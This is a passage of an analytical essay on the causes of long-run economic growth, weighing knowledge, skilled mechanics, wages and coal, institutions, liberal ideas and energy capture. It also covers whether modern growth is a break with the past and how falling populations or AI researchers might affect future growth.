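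The list of subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* probably shows where educated people had long lived, because places with scientific societies before 1750, or with many Protestants in 1670, later had more subscribers. Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* itself made anyone knowledgeable. Their study is good evidence that educated people helped their towns to use new machinery. It is weaker evidence of where the machinery came from, because France adopted much of it from Britain. A comparison of cities also cannot show how much of their growth came at the expense of other places.

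### Mechanics and engineers

Britain's advantage may have been its skilled craftsmen. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that inventors in Britain succeeded because they could hire people capable of building what they designed. The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson made an advanced lathe around 1750, about forty years before similar ones appeared in Britain and America, but nobody in France developed it. Cotton machinery needed precisely made rollers and gears, which watchmakers knew how to cut. A 1799 insurance policy for a textile mill valued the machinery, listed as "clockmaker's work", at £950 and the power supply at £350.

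To test the idea, Kelly and colleagues tried to explain why the share of men working in textiles in 1831 varied across England's 41 counties. They estimated each county's earlier mechanical skill from the 1851 census by counting how many men born there and aged 60 or over were mechanics and toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

Skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the variation in textile employment between counties. Textile employment was about 2% higher where the supply of skilled men was 1% larger, and about 6% lower where wages were 1% higher. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal added little. Skill, wages and market access explained little about shoemaking, woodworking and other trades whose techniques were not changing, as one would expect if skill mattered mainly for new machinery.

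By the 1790s, however, the cotton industry was already growing and could have attracted mechanics or encouraged boys to train. Kelly and colleagues used the mid-eighteenth-century cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker as an instrument for skill, since training should have been cheap where metalworkers were plentiful. The results did not change, which makes it less likely that the textile industry created the skills. But cheap training could also reflect other local advantages, and the sample is small, at 41 counties.

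These mechanics learned mostly by practicing under their masters. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the role of knowledge in the broad sense than for Mokyr's emphasis on understanding. Nuvolari says Mokyr regards such skills as strongly influenced by a scientific mentality, but the county figures cannot show whether they were.

Skills also do not explain the timing very well. Van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid found that watermills and the skilled wrights who built them helped determine where English industry was located from the thirteenth century until just before the Industrial Revolution. If skilled workers had been concentrated in the same places for five hundred years, something else must have changed in the eighteenth century, such as the machines they could build or the size of the market.

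One possible explanation is that inventing became a job. Walker Hanlon studied this change in *The Rise of the Engineer* (2025), which Nuvolari lists among the quantitative studies that agree with Mokyr's account. In Jones's formula for new ideas, a profession of inventors raises the number of people looking for ideas even if the population doesn't grow. It may also make each inventor better at finding them, since a professional can apply lessons from one project to the next.

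Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, argues that for much of the development process, growth depended less on creating technologies than on conditions that led people to acquire skills and have fewer children. His argument about skills is also about knowledge, because widespread skills help a country use what others have discovered. Smaller families are an alternative explanation for growth in income per person, but they cannot explain why total output grew faster.

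### High wages and coal

Allen, who made the calculations about early farming villages, thinks British inventors and manufacturers had better incentives, not better ideas. In his 2009 book on the Industrial Revolution, he argued that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable in Britain to replace workers with machines that burned fuel. Suppose a machine costs £50 a year to own and run and does the work of two people. An employer who pays each worker £30 a year would save £10 a year by using it, but one who pays £20 would lose £10. French manufacturers, who paid lower wages, could therefore have known all about such a machine and still been right not to use it.

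The high-wage explanation is a serious rival to the claim that a lack of knowledge held growth back. But Kelly and colleagues found that industry grew in the low-wage north of England and declined in the high-wage south. They also argue that English labourers cost no more than French ones relative to their output, and that highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper in England.

The county evidence is inconclusive. Wages in Lancashire could have been low for England but still high enough, by European standards, to make machines worthwhile. Historians still dispute how high British wages were. Nuvolari, following Crafts, expects the two explanations to prove complementary. This seems reasonable, because high wages can make people want a machine without giving them the knowledge to build it. Allen's theory therefore mostly explains why people looked for certain techniques and adopted them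 when they did.

The historian E. A. Wrigley made a different case for coal. An economy that gets its heat from firewood and its power from animals needs land for both, as well as for food. Coal removed much of that limit because a mine takes up far less land than the forest it replaces. Burning more coal in an ordinary hearth requires no new idea, so this kind of growth, like growth from clearing new fields, needs an explanation other than new knowledge.

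Coal was of limited use without new techniques. Deeper mines flooded, and miners needed pumps to drain them. Blacksmiths could use coal easily, but ironmakers had to learn how to smelt with it. Kelly and colleagues found that metal industries needed coal nearby but did not appear everywhere that had it. Heavy metalworking was concentrated in parts of the West Midlands where people had been building up expertise since at least the sixteenth century. The researchers argue that coal mattered to early industry mainly as cheap heat, which over the centuries allowed Britain to train an unusually large number of metalworkers.

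Mokyr thinks that without Britain, continental Europe would have had an industrial revolution a few decades later, using more French water power and Dutch wind power. Nobody can test this claim, and it is less plausible for railways and steelworks than for textile mills.

### Growth as energy capture

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris puts energy at the centre of all human history. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), he treats prosperity as the amount of energy people capture and use, starting with the roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a person needs each day. In 1971 the geoscientist Earl Cook estimated that daily energy use per person had risen from about 2,000 kilocalories among early humans to 230,000 in North America. Cook gave no sources, but Morris reached similar figures from his own evidence for the last 16,000 years.

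In Morris's series, growth sped up after the first plough farming around 6000 BC, the first governments around 3000 BC, the spread of intercontinental trade from about AD 1600, and the use of fossil fuels from about 1800. But energy capture fell between AD 100 and 600, and did not return to Roman levels until about 1100, in Song China.

Morris uses this record to argue that economists understate how much changed before 1800. Diets in 1500 were typically no better than in 4000 BC, but houses were much better, and he estimates that people's material goods had roughly tripled. This usefully corrects the idea that incomes never rose, although his series tracks the peak level of energy capture, not the world average.

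Morris, however, describes the rise in energy capture as a "side-effect of cumulative cultural evolution". In his account, people captured more energy because they had learned how, so energy capture is not an alternative to knowledge as an explanation of growth. Energy is also an imperfect measure of growth. A modern lamp gives far more light than a candle for the same energy, and a total of kilocalories would not count that improvement.

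### Institutions

North, and later Acemoglu and Robinson, gave Britain's political institutions much of the credit for the Industrial Revolution. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament could restrain a king who wanted to seize property or break his promises to lenders. People then had more reason to invest in canals or untried machines. If they mostly invested in things they already knew how to build, the resulting growth would not have come from new knowledge.

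The wage-based estimates suggest that English productivity had probably begun to grow decades before 1688, which is a problem for this argument. Clark's evidence also shows that property was already secure in medieval England. The events of 1688 probably did not start growth, though they could have helped to sustain it.

Mokyr emphasises that Britain could change its rules without a revolution. Parliament removed old restrictions, while France needed a revolution to do so and then spent a generation at war. British governments also put down riots against new machinery, whereas rulers elsewhere were more willing to compromise. He thinks these advantages explain why Britain led, but that they were temporary because inventors across Europe had contributed to the new technology. Chlorine bleaching, gas lighting and a new loom for patterned cloth all owed much to inventors on the Continent, though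 manufacturers first used them on a large scale in Britain.

Other institutions affected knowledge directly. In his lecture, Mokyr lists rewards for talented people who challenge accepted ideas, open competition between ideas, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too weak. Such institutions help to explain why people learned more, so they are not an alternative to knowledge as an explanation of growth.

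Squicciarini and Voigtländer offer some evidence that knowledge mattered separately from political institutions. Cities with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* grew faster both before and after the French Revolution. But all the cities they studied had the same national government at any one time, so the study cannot show what would have happened under British laws.

### The standing of innovators

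The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thinks the decisive change was in how people regarded ordinary men and women who tried something new. In *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*, she argues that liberal ideas, first in Holland and then in Britain, gave such people "equality of permission", meaning they no longer needed a superior's approval to open a shop, try out a machine or compete with an established business.

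She argues largely by elimination. Incomes in the richest countries have risen by about 3,000%, so the cause must be large enough to explain that rise, new, and present first where the growth began. Rome had good property rights, China had long canals, Japan had a long peace, Italy had science and Portugal had an empire, but the Industrial Revolution did not begin in any of them. She considers railways and banks too small to account for the increase, and points out that Sweden had iron ore and charcoal long before it prospered. Growth there took off only after liberal reforms in the mid-nineteenth century.

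Ruling out a cause because it was present earlier without producing industrialization works well if the cause stayed the same, but less well if it accumulated. A stock of techniques can grow slowly for thousands of years and then very fast, as in the model of Koppl and colleagues. The presence of science in Italy in 1650 therefore does not show that science was unimportant by 1850. Conditions that had each existed before could also have produced industrialization when they first occurred together.

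Another difficulty is that some of the British reforms McCloskey cites came after inventors had produced many of the famous machines. Legal equality for Catholics, the abolition of Caribbean slavery and free imports of wheat all came in the nineteenth century. She answers that liberal ideas changed before the laws did, but this makes it harder to say when the cause began.

She also cites China after 1978 and India after 1991, where incomes rose many times over once governments allowed more private enterprise. These cases are strong evidence that such permission matters for growth, but weaker evidence about how modern growth began, because Chinese and Indian firms could adopt techniques that people elsewhere had spent two centuries developing.

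McCloskey accepts that new ideas made the world rich. She starts from the point that every innovation begins as an idea, and asks why so many more people began to act on their ideas. Her account is an alternative to Mokyr's explanation of why knowledge grew, but it is consistent with the claim that the growth of knowledge raised output. Britain had liberal ideas, scientific societies and skilled mechanics at the same time, so historians cannot tell from British history alone how much each contributed.

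## Whether modern civilisation differs in kind

Historians can agree that the faster growth of knowledge in modern Europe made people richer, but disagree about why knowledge grew faster. They may also disagree about whether it created a new kind of society or only sped up an old process. If modern growth continues a process that began with the first foragers, it could well speed up again, but if it began with unusual conditions in a few European countries, it could end when those conditions do.

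### The case for continuity

If knowledge has always driven growth, modern industry continues a very old process at a faster rate. People have always looked for better ways of doing things and copied the ones that worked. The difference in speed is enough to explain why earlier economies seem not to have grown. Output that doubles every 1,000 years grows by about 3.5% in fifty years, which hardly anyone would notice, while output that doubles every 15 years grows tenfold in that time.

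*Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, makes a similar case for science. Galileo could not have studied the heavens through a telescope without skilled craftsmen. Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham had made systematic observations centuries earlier, and Roger Bacon was writing about how to form and test hypotheses in the 1200s. Builders also improved their bridges long before Newton's laws could explain why the bridges stood up. The essay adds that if seventeenth-century scholars had suddenly discovered how to learn, they would soon have applied the discovery to every science, but they made most of their early progress in astronomy and the study of motion.

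That last argument is weak, because a new method can take a long time to spread. Farming was new, and it took thousands of years to reach Scandinavia. The rest of the essay shows that modern science depended on earlier knowledge, but not that earlier knowledge had been growing in the same way or had much effect on output.

### Better ways of spreading innovations

Anyone who believes in continuity also has to explain why growth sped up so much. In his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes four jumps in growth to better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them.

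| Change | How innovations then spread | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms pass useful genes to their offspring | 30 million years (largest animal brain) |
| Culture | People copy behaviour that works | 250,000 years |
| Farming | Travel, trade and conquest connect settled societies | 1,000 years |
| Industry | Distant experts share techniques | 15 years |

Hanson is fairly confident about the first two rows. For farming, he thinks it plausible that many separate networks merged into one when people settled in one place and lived closer together. He is least sure about industry, but his best guess is European science, whose experts shared techniques "via math and Latin".

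On this account, modern civilisation is new mainly in how quickly a good idea reaches the people who can use it. Modern people need not be any more inventive than their ancestors. Some evidence from prehistory points the same way. Britain, for example, fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off, so contact with other people's ideas mattered.

But spreading knowledge is hard to separate from creating it. As a reader commented under Hanson's post, natural selection needs new variations as well as a way to pass them on, and people who copy a technique often change it. Language and writing are a bigger problem for Hanson's theory. Both clearly improved how people share what they know, yet Hanson says neither changed the growth rate when it appeared. He suggests they were necessary for later jumps but not sufficient. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because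 he can call any improvement in communication a cause if growth jumped and a precondition if it did not.

Hanson also infers that one final innovation probably set off each jump, because each transition took much less time than a single doubling had taken before it. This test is far too easy for farming to pass. The doubling time before farming was about 250,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed, so even a very slow transition with dozens of causes would count as sudden.

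### The case for a break

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The evolution of culture* (1994), argues that modern Western society is the only one that has changed fast enough for its members to notice. People in most long-lived societies saw kings die and famines come, but they could expect to grow old with the same technology and moral values they had known as children.

Deutsch thinks such societies stayed the same because of the kinds of ideas that survived in them. Everyone who learns an idea can alter or reject it, so an idea lasts for many generations only if something makes people keep copying it faithfully. In a 2011 radio interview (transcribed in Jordan 2012), Deutsch distinguished ideas that people pass on because they find them useful from ideas that stop people from criticising them, such as belief in a god who punishes anyone who stops believing. According to Times Higher Education's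 review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he contrasts societies open to criticism, such as Athens, with closed ones such as Sparta.

Deutsch thinks the search for explanations that are hard to vary ended the stagnation. His talk *A new way to explain explanation* illustrates this with a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm at that time of year, they could easily have changed the myth to say that Demeter sends the heat there. The modern explanation is harder to change. If the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, they have to be opposite in the two hemispheres, and a single contrary observation would have refuted the explanation. He doesn't think that testing ideas or rejecting authority was enough, because myths can also make testable predictions and people had rejected authorities many times before.

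Deutsch's picture of the past is too static. A society whose output doubled every 1,000 years would have looked unchanging to its members even if they were learning all the time. He has also said, in a passage quoted in the Strange Loop Canon essay, that geologists cannot distinguish artefacts made within 10,000 years of each other. That may be true of the earliest stone tools, but in the last 10,000 years people went from stone to bronze to iron. Some improvements also don't need a good explanation. The students in Lille made their wheel faster without understanding it any better. Deutsch's view is more plausible if he means that progress without explanations eventually stops, which is close to Mokyr's view.

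Mokyr (2002) also thinks the cause of growth changed. In *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, he writes that economies long ago grew even though their techniques changed little and slowly. Each spurt of growth eventually ran into an obstacle that its own success had helped create. In the last two centuries, by contrast, even two world wars did not slow the leading economies in the long run.

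The historian Stephen Davies emphasises living standards. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he distinguishes extensive growth, in which people produce more by using more land, labour and capital, from intensive growth, in which they produce more from the same inputs. He thinks intensive growth became sustained only after about 1760. Average world income is now 16 times its 1800 level. That is four doublings, while population has doubled about three times, so higher incomes account for more than half of the growth in total output since 1800, but very little of the growth before then.

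Davies says in *How the World Got Modern* that the main change took place within two generations, between 1770 and 1830. He thinks it was so large that a different civilisation has replaced Western civilisation, much as Western civilisation replaced that of the ancient world.

The productivity figures do not support such an abrupt change. English productivity probably began to rise around 1600, and on the revised estimates it was still growing very slowly in the early nineteenth century. Davies's distinction between kinds of growth also cannot show what drove past growth, because when a better crop feeds more people, it counts the gains mostly as extensive growth.

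### The marks of a modern society

Faster growth is the most obvious difference between modern and earlier societies, but it is poor evidence of a unique break. Hanson estimates that farming shortened the economy's doubling time about 240-fold, and industry about 60-fold. Anyone who thinks industry created a new kind of society because it sped up growth has even more reason to think the same of farming.

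Rising incomes can also be explained without a new driver of growth. In Kremer's model, incomes rise once technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, so slightly faster improvement can be enough for children to live better than their parents did.

Deliberate research is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind. In a reply to Davies, Goldstone describes a new "engineering culture" in Europe from the late seventeenth century. People learned to measure things that had once been abstract, such as heat and work, and could use the measurements to design better machines. They also began to expect a golden age in the future, whereas most civilisations had placed it in the past. An engineer who can calculate how much work a pump must do uses a different kind of method from a craftsman who tries one pump after another. But this is a change in how people acquire knowledge, so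 knowledge could still have driven growth before it.

Falling fertility changed how growth works. In Kremer's theory, better techniques led to more people, who produced more ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the end of this feedback to about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose. The growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900, as one would expect if the feedback had stopped. Knowledge could have been the main driver of growth both before and after 1880, but population growth no longer speeds up the growth of knowledge in the same way.

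Freedom from the limits of land is the hardest of these changes to reconcile with a single driver. Extra cropland accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in China's farm output between 980 and 1840, while modern economies can grow many times over without adding much land. If growth depended mainly on land before and on ideas afterwards, its main driver changed. Someone who thinks the driver stayed the same can reply that people needed new techniques to use much of the land, and later to replace firewood with coal. This reply is convincing for the drained fields of Holland but weak for the abandoned Chinese fields that settlers farmed again under the Qing.

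In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel gives a longer list of differences, including slow transport, widespread poverty and lack of freedom, and the absence of modern financial and legal institutions. He also thinks the drivers of growth changed more than once. Human evolution may have been the main driver for most of the foraging era, and foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital.

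Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely. If seven things affect growth, it should speed up gradually unless something makes them all change together. Garfinkel answered that most of them did change within the same few centuries, and that one change may have led to another. In Allen's account, for example, growing trade helped to raise the English wages that made coal-burning machines profitable. Garfinkel admits that he has never found such chains of causes fully satisfying. They suggest how old processes could combine to produce a new kind of economy, but they make it harder to pick out one driver.

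### The same driver in different societies

Societies can share a driver of growth and still be very different. If Hanson is right, knowledge drove growth among both foragers and farmers, yet a foraging camp that shares its food and moves on has little in common with a village that owns its harvest and stores it for the winter. So Davies could be right that modern civilisation is new even if Hanson is right about what drove growth. Davies himself calls innovation the ultimate cause of the modern transformation.

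Economic growth can also have different drivers in similar societies. Chinese farmers under the Song raised output partly with a new variety of rice, while those who resettled empty fields in the seventeenth century did so with old methods. Both groups lived in farming empires where population growth tended to absorb any gain in income.

Many differences that historians cite are weak evidence about the cause of growth. Davies notes that ordinary people can now live alone, which was once almost impossible even for the rich, and that the political and social position of women has changed greatly. These changes matter greatly to how people live, but they would be just as striking if knowledge had driven growth for two million years. Mokyr's claim about slow technical change, however, does conflict with Hanson's, because it concerns the cause of growth.

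### Whether growth will speed up again

Hanson's account of the past leads him to expect another jump in the growth rate. In 2000, he estimated its size by assuming it would speed up growth about as much as earlier jumps had. In his preferred model, those jumps had shortened the economy's doubling time by factors of roughly 160, 240 and 150. Dividing the industrial era's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a new doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

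If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson accepts that such growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. In 2022 he forecast more loosely that the economy would start to double every few weeks or months within the next 150 years or so. If the pattern holds, the cause will be a faster way of spreading innovations, though he doesn't know what it would be. His suggestions include a new kind of language and the direct transfer of brain states.

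The close agreement between the three estimates is misleading. One of the three factors compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains, which is not economic growth. Hanson's other model fits the data almost as well and gives doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years. The timing is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, his preferred model would have put the next jump in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

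Deutsch says that predicting a trend will continue, without a good account of its cause, is like saying a wizard did it. Hanson can partly answer this objection, because he proposes a cause and thinks innovations still spread far more slowly than they could. But he cannot say what would make them spread sixty times faster. *A note on historical economic growth* concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, though it calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

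If Garfinkel is right that the Industrial Revolution could have been a one-off transition, history gives much less reason to expect another. Christiano replied that even irregular jumps in the past should leave people unsure whether growth will carry on as it has in recent decades. This seems right. The two jumps since the first foragers show that growth rates can change enormously, but they are too few to estimate when a third will come.

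Growth could also slow down. Davies thinks competition between European states gave rulers a reason to encourage innovation, which they had usually feared because it weakened their position. He warns that without such competition, or if regulation and established businesses block newcomers, the last two centuries could prove to be one long burst of innovation. The Strange Loop Canon essay calls progress inevitable, as the natural result of accumulated knowledge. The history of the farming era favours Davies here, since neither Song China nor seventeenth-century Holland sustained its rise in incomes.

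### Shrinking populations and machine researchers

A shrinking population could end growth even if institutions stay healthy. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts with a simple model in which ideas come from people:

output = A^σ N

growth rate of A = αN

N = N₀e^(−ηt)

In a model where people produce the ideas that raise output, growth slows as the population falls because fewer people produce fewer ideas. If income per person is growing at a rate g when the decline begins, and the population shrinks at a rate η, income per person approaches its starting level multiplied by e^(g/η).

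Suppose that income is growing by 1% a year and population begins to fall by 1% a year. Growth is then about 1% in the first year, 0.99% in the second and 0.98% in the third. The gains keep shrinking, and income never rises above 2.7 times its starting level. If ideas also get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues report, the limit is about 1.6 to 1.9 times the starting level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

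In these models, the problem arises only if the population keeps falling. A constant population, even a small one, would go on raising living standards without limit, though more and more slowly if ideas became harder to find. But a lasting decline is a real possibility. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses, women in China and in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children, while a stable population needs slightly more than two.

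Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* by assuming that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the economy. He puts numbers on it in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* with this formula:

T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

Suppose one economy doubles every 23.9 years and another, starting at the same size, halves every 60 years. The growing economy would take about 43 years to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. If the world economy starts to shrink 30 years from now, the world can therefore expect only as much further innovation as about 73 years of continued growth would bring. With halving times of 30 and 120 years, the totals are 58 and 92 years.

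This looks inconsistent with an economy that doubles every few weeks, but Hanson's pause would happen only if the world stayed in its present growth mode. The forecast also depends on the link between population and ideas, which is one of the less certain parts of Kremer's theory. In Jones's own simulation of the past, population growth accounted for less than half of the rise in new ideas.

Machines might make up for the missing researchers. Coefficient Giving suggests that if AI systems could do people's work in research and production, extra output would pay for more systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. In Jones's model, a machine that could do everything a researcher does would count as another person. AI systems already do part of a researcher's work, but the number of people still limits the pace of research as long as people have to do the rest. According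 to McDowell (2026), Jones has considered outcomes ranging from AI merely keeping growth steady until the next big innovation to AI creating endless abundance.

Making better use of existing talent could also delay the slowdown. A discussant of Jones's work at the Hoover Institution argued that the world hardly taps its potential ingenuity. Giving more people the chance to invent would not solve the problem permanently, because the share of people who have that chance cannot rise above 100%. Birth rates might recover too. Jones notes that groups with large families could become a growing share of the population, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. The Center for Global Development expects growth in living standards to slow eventually but sees "no reason to panic", since ten billion people living sustainably with the best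 available technology would be far better off than their ancestors could have imagined.
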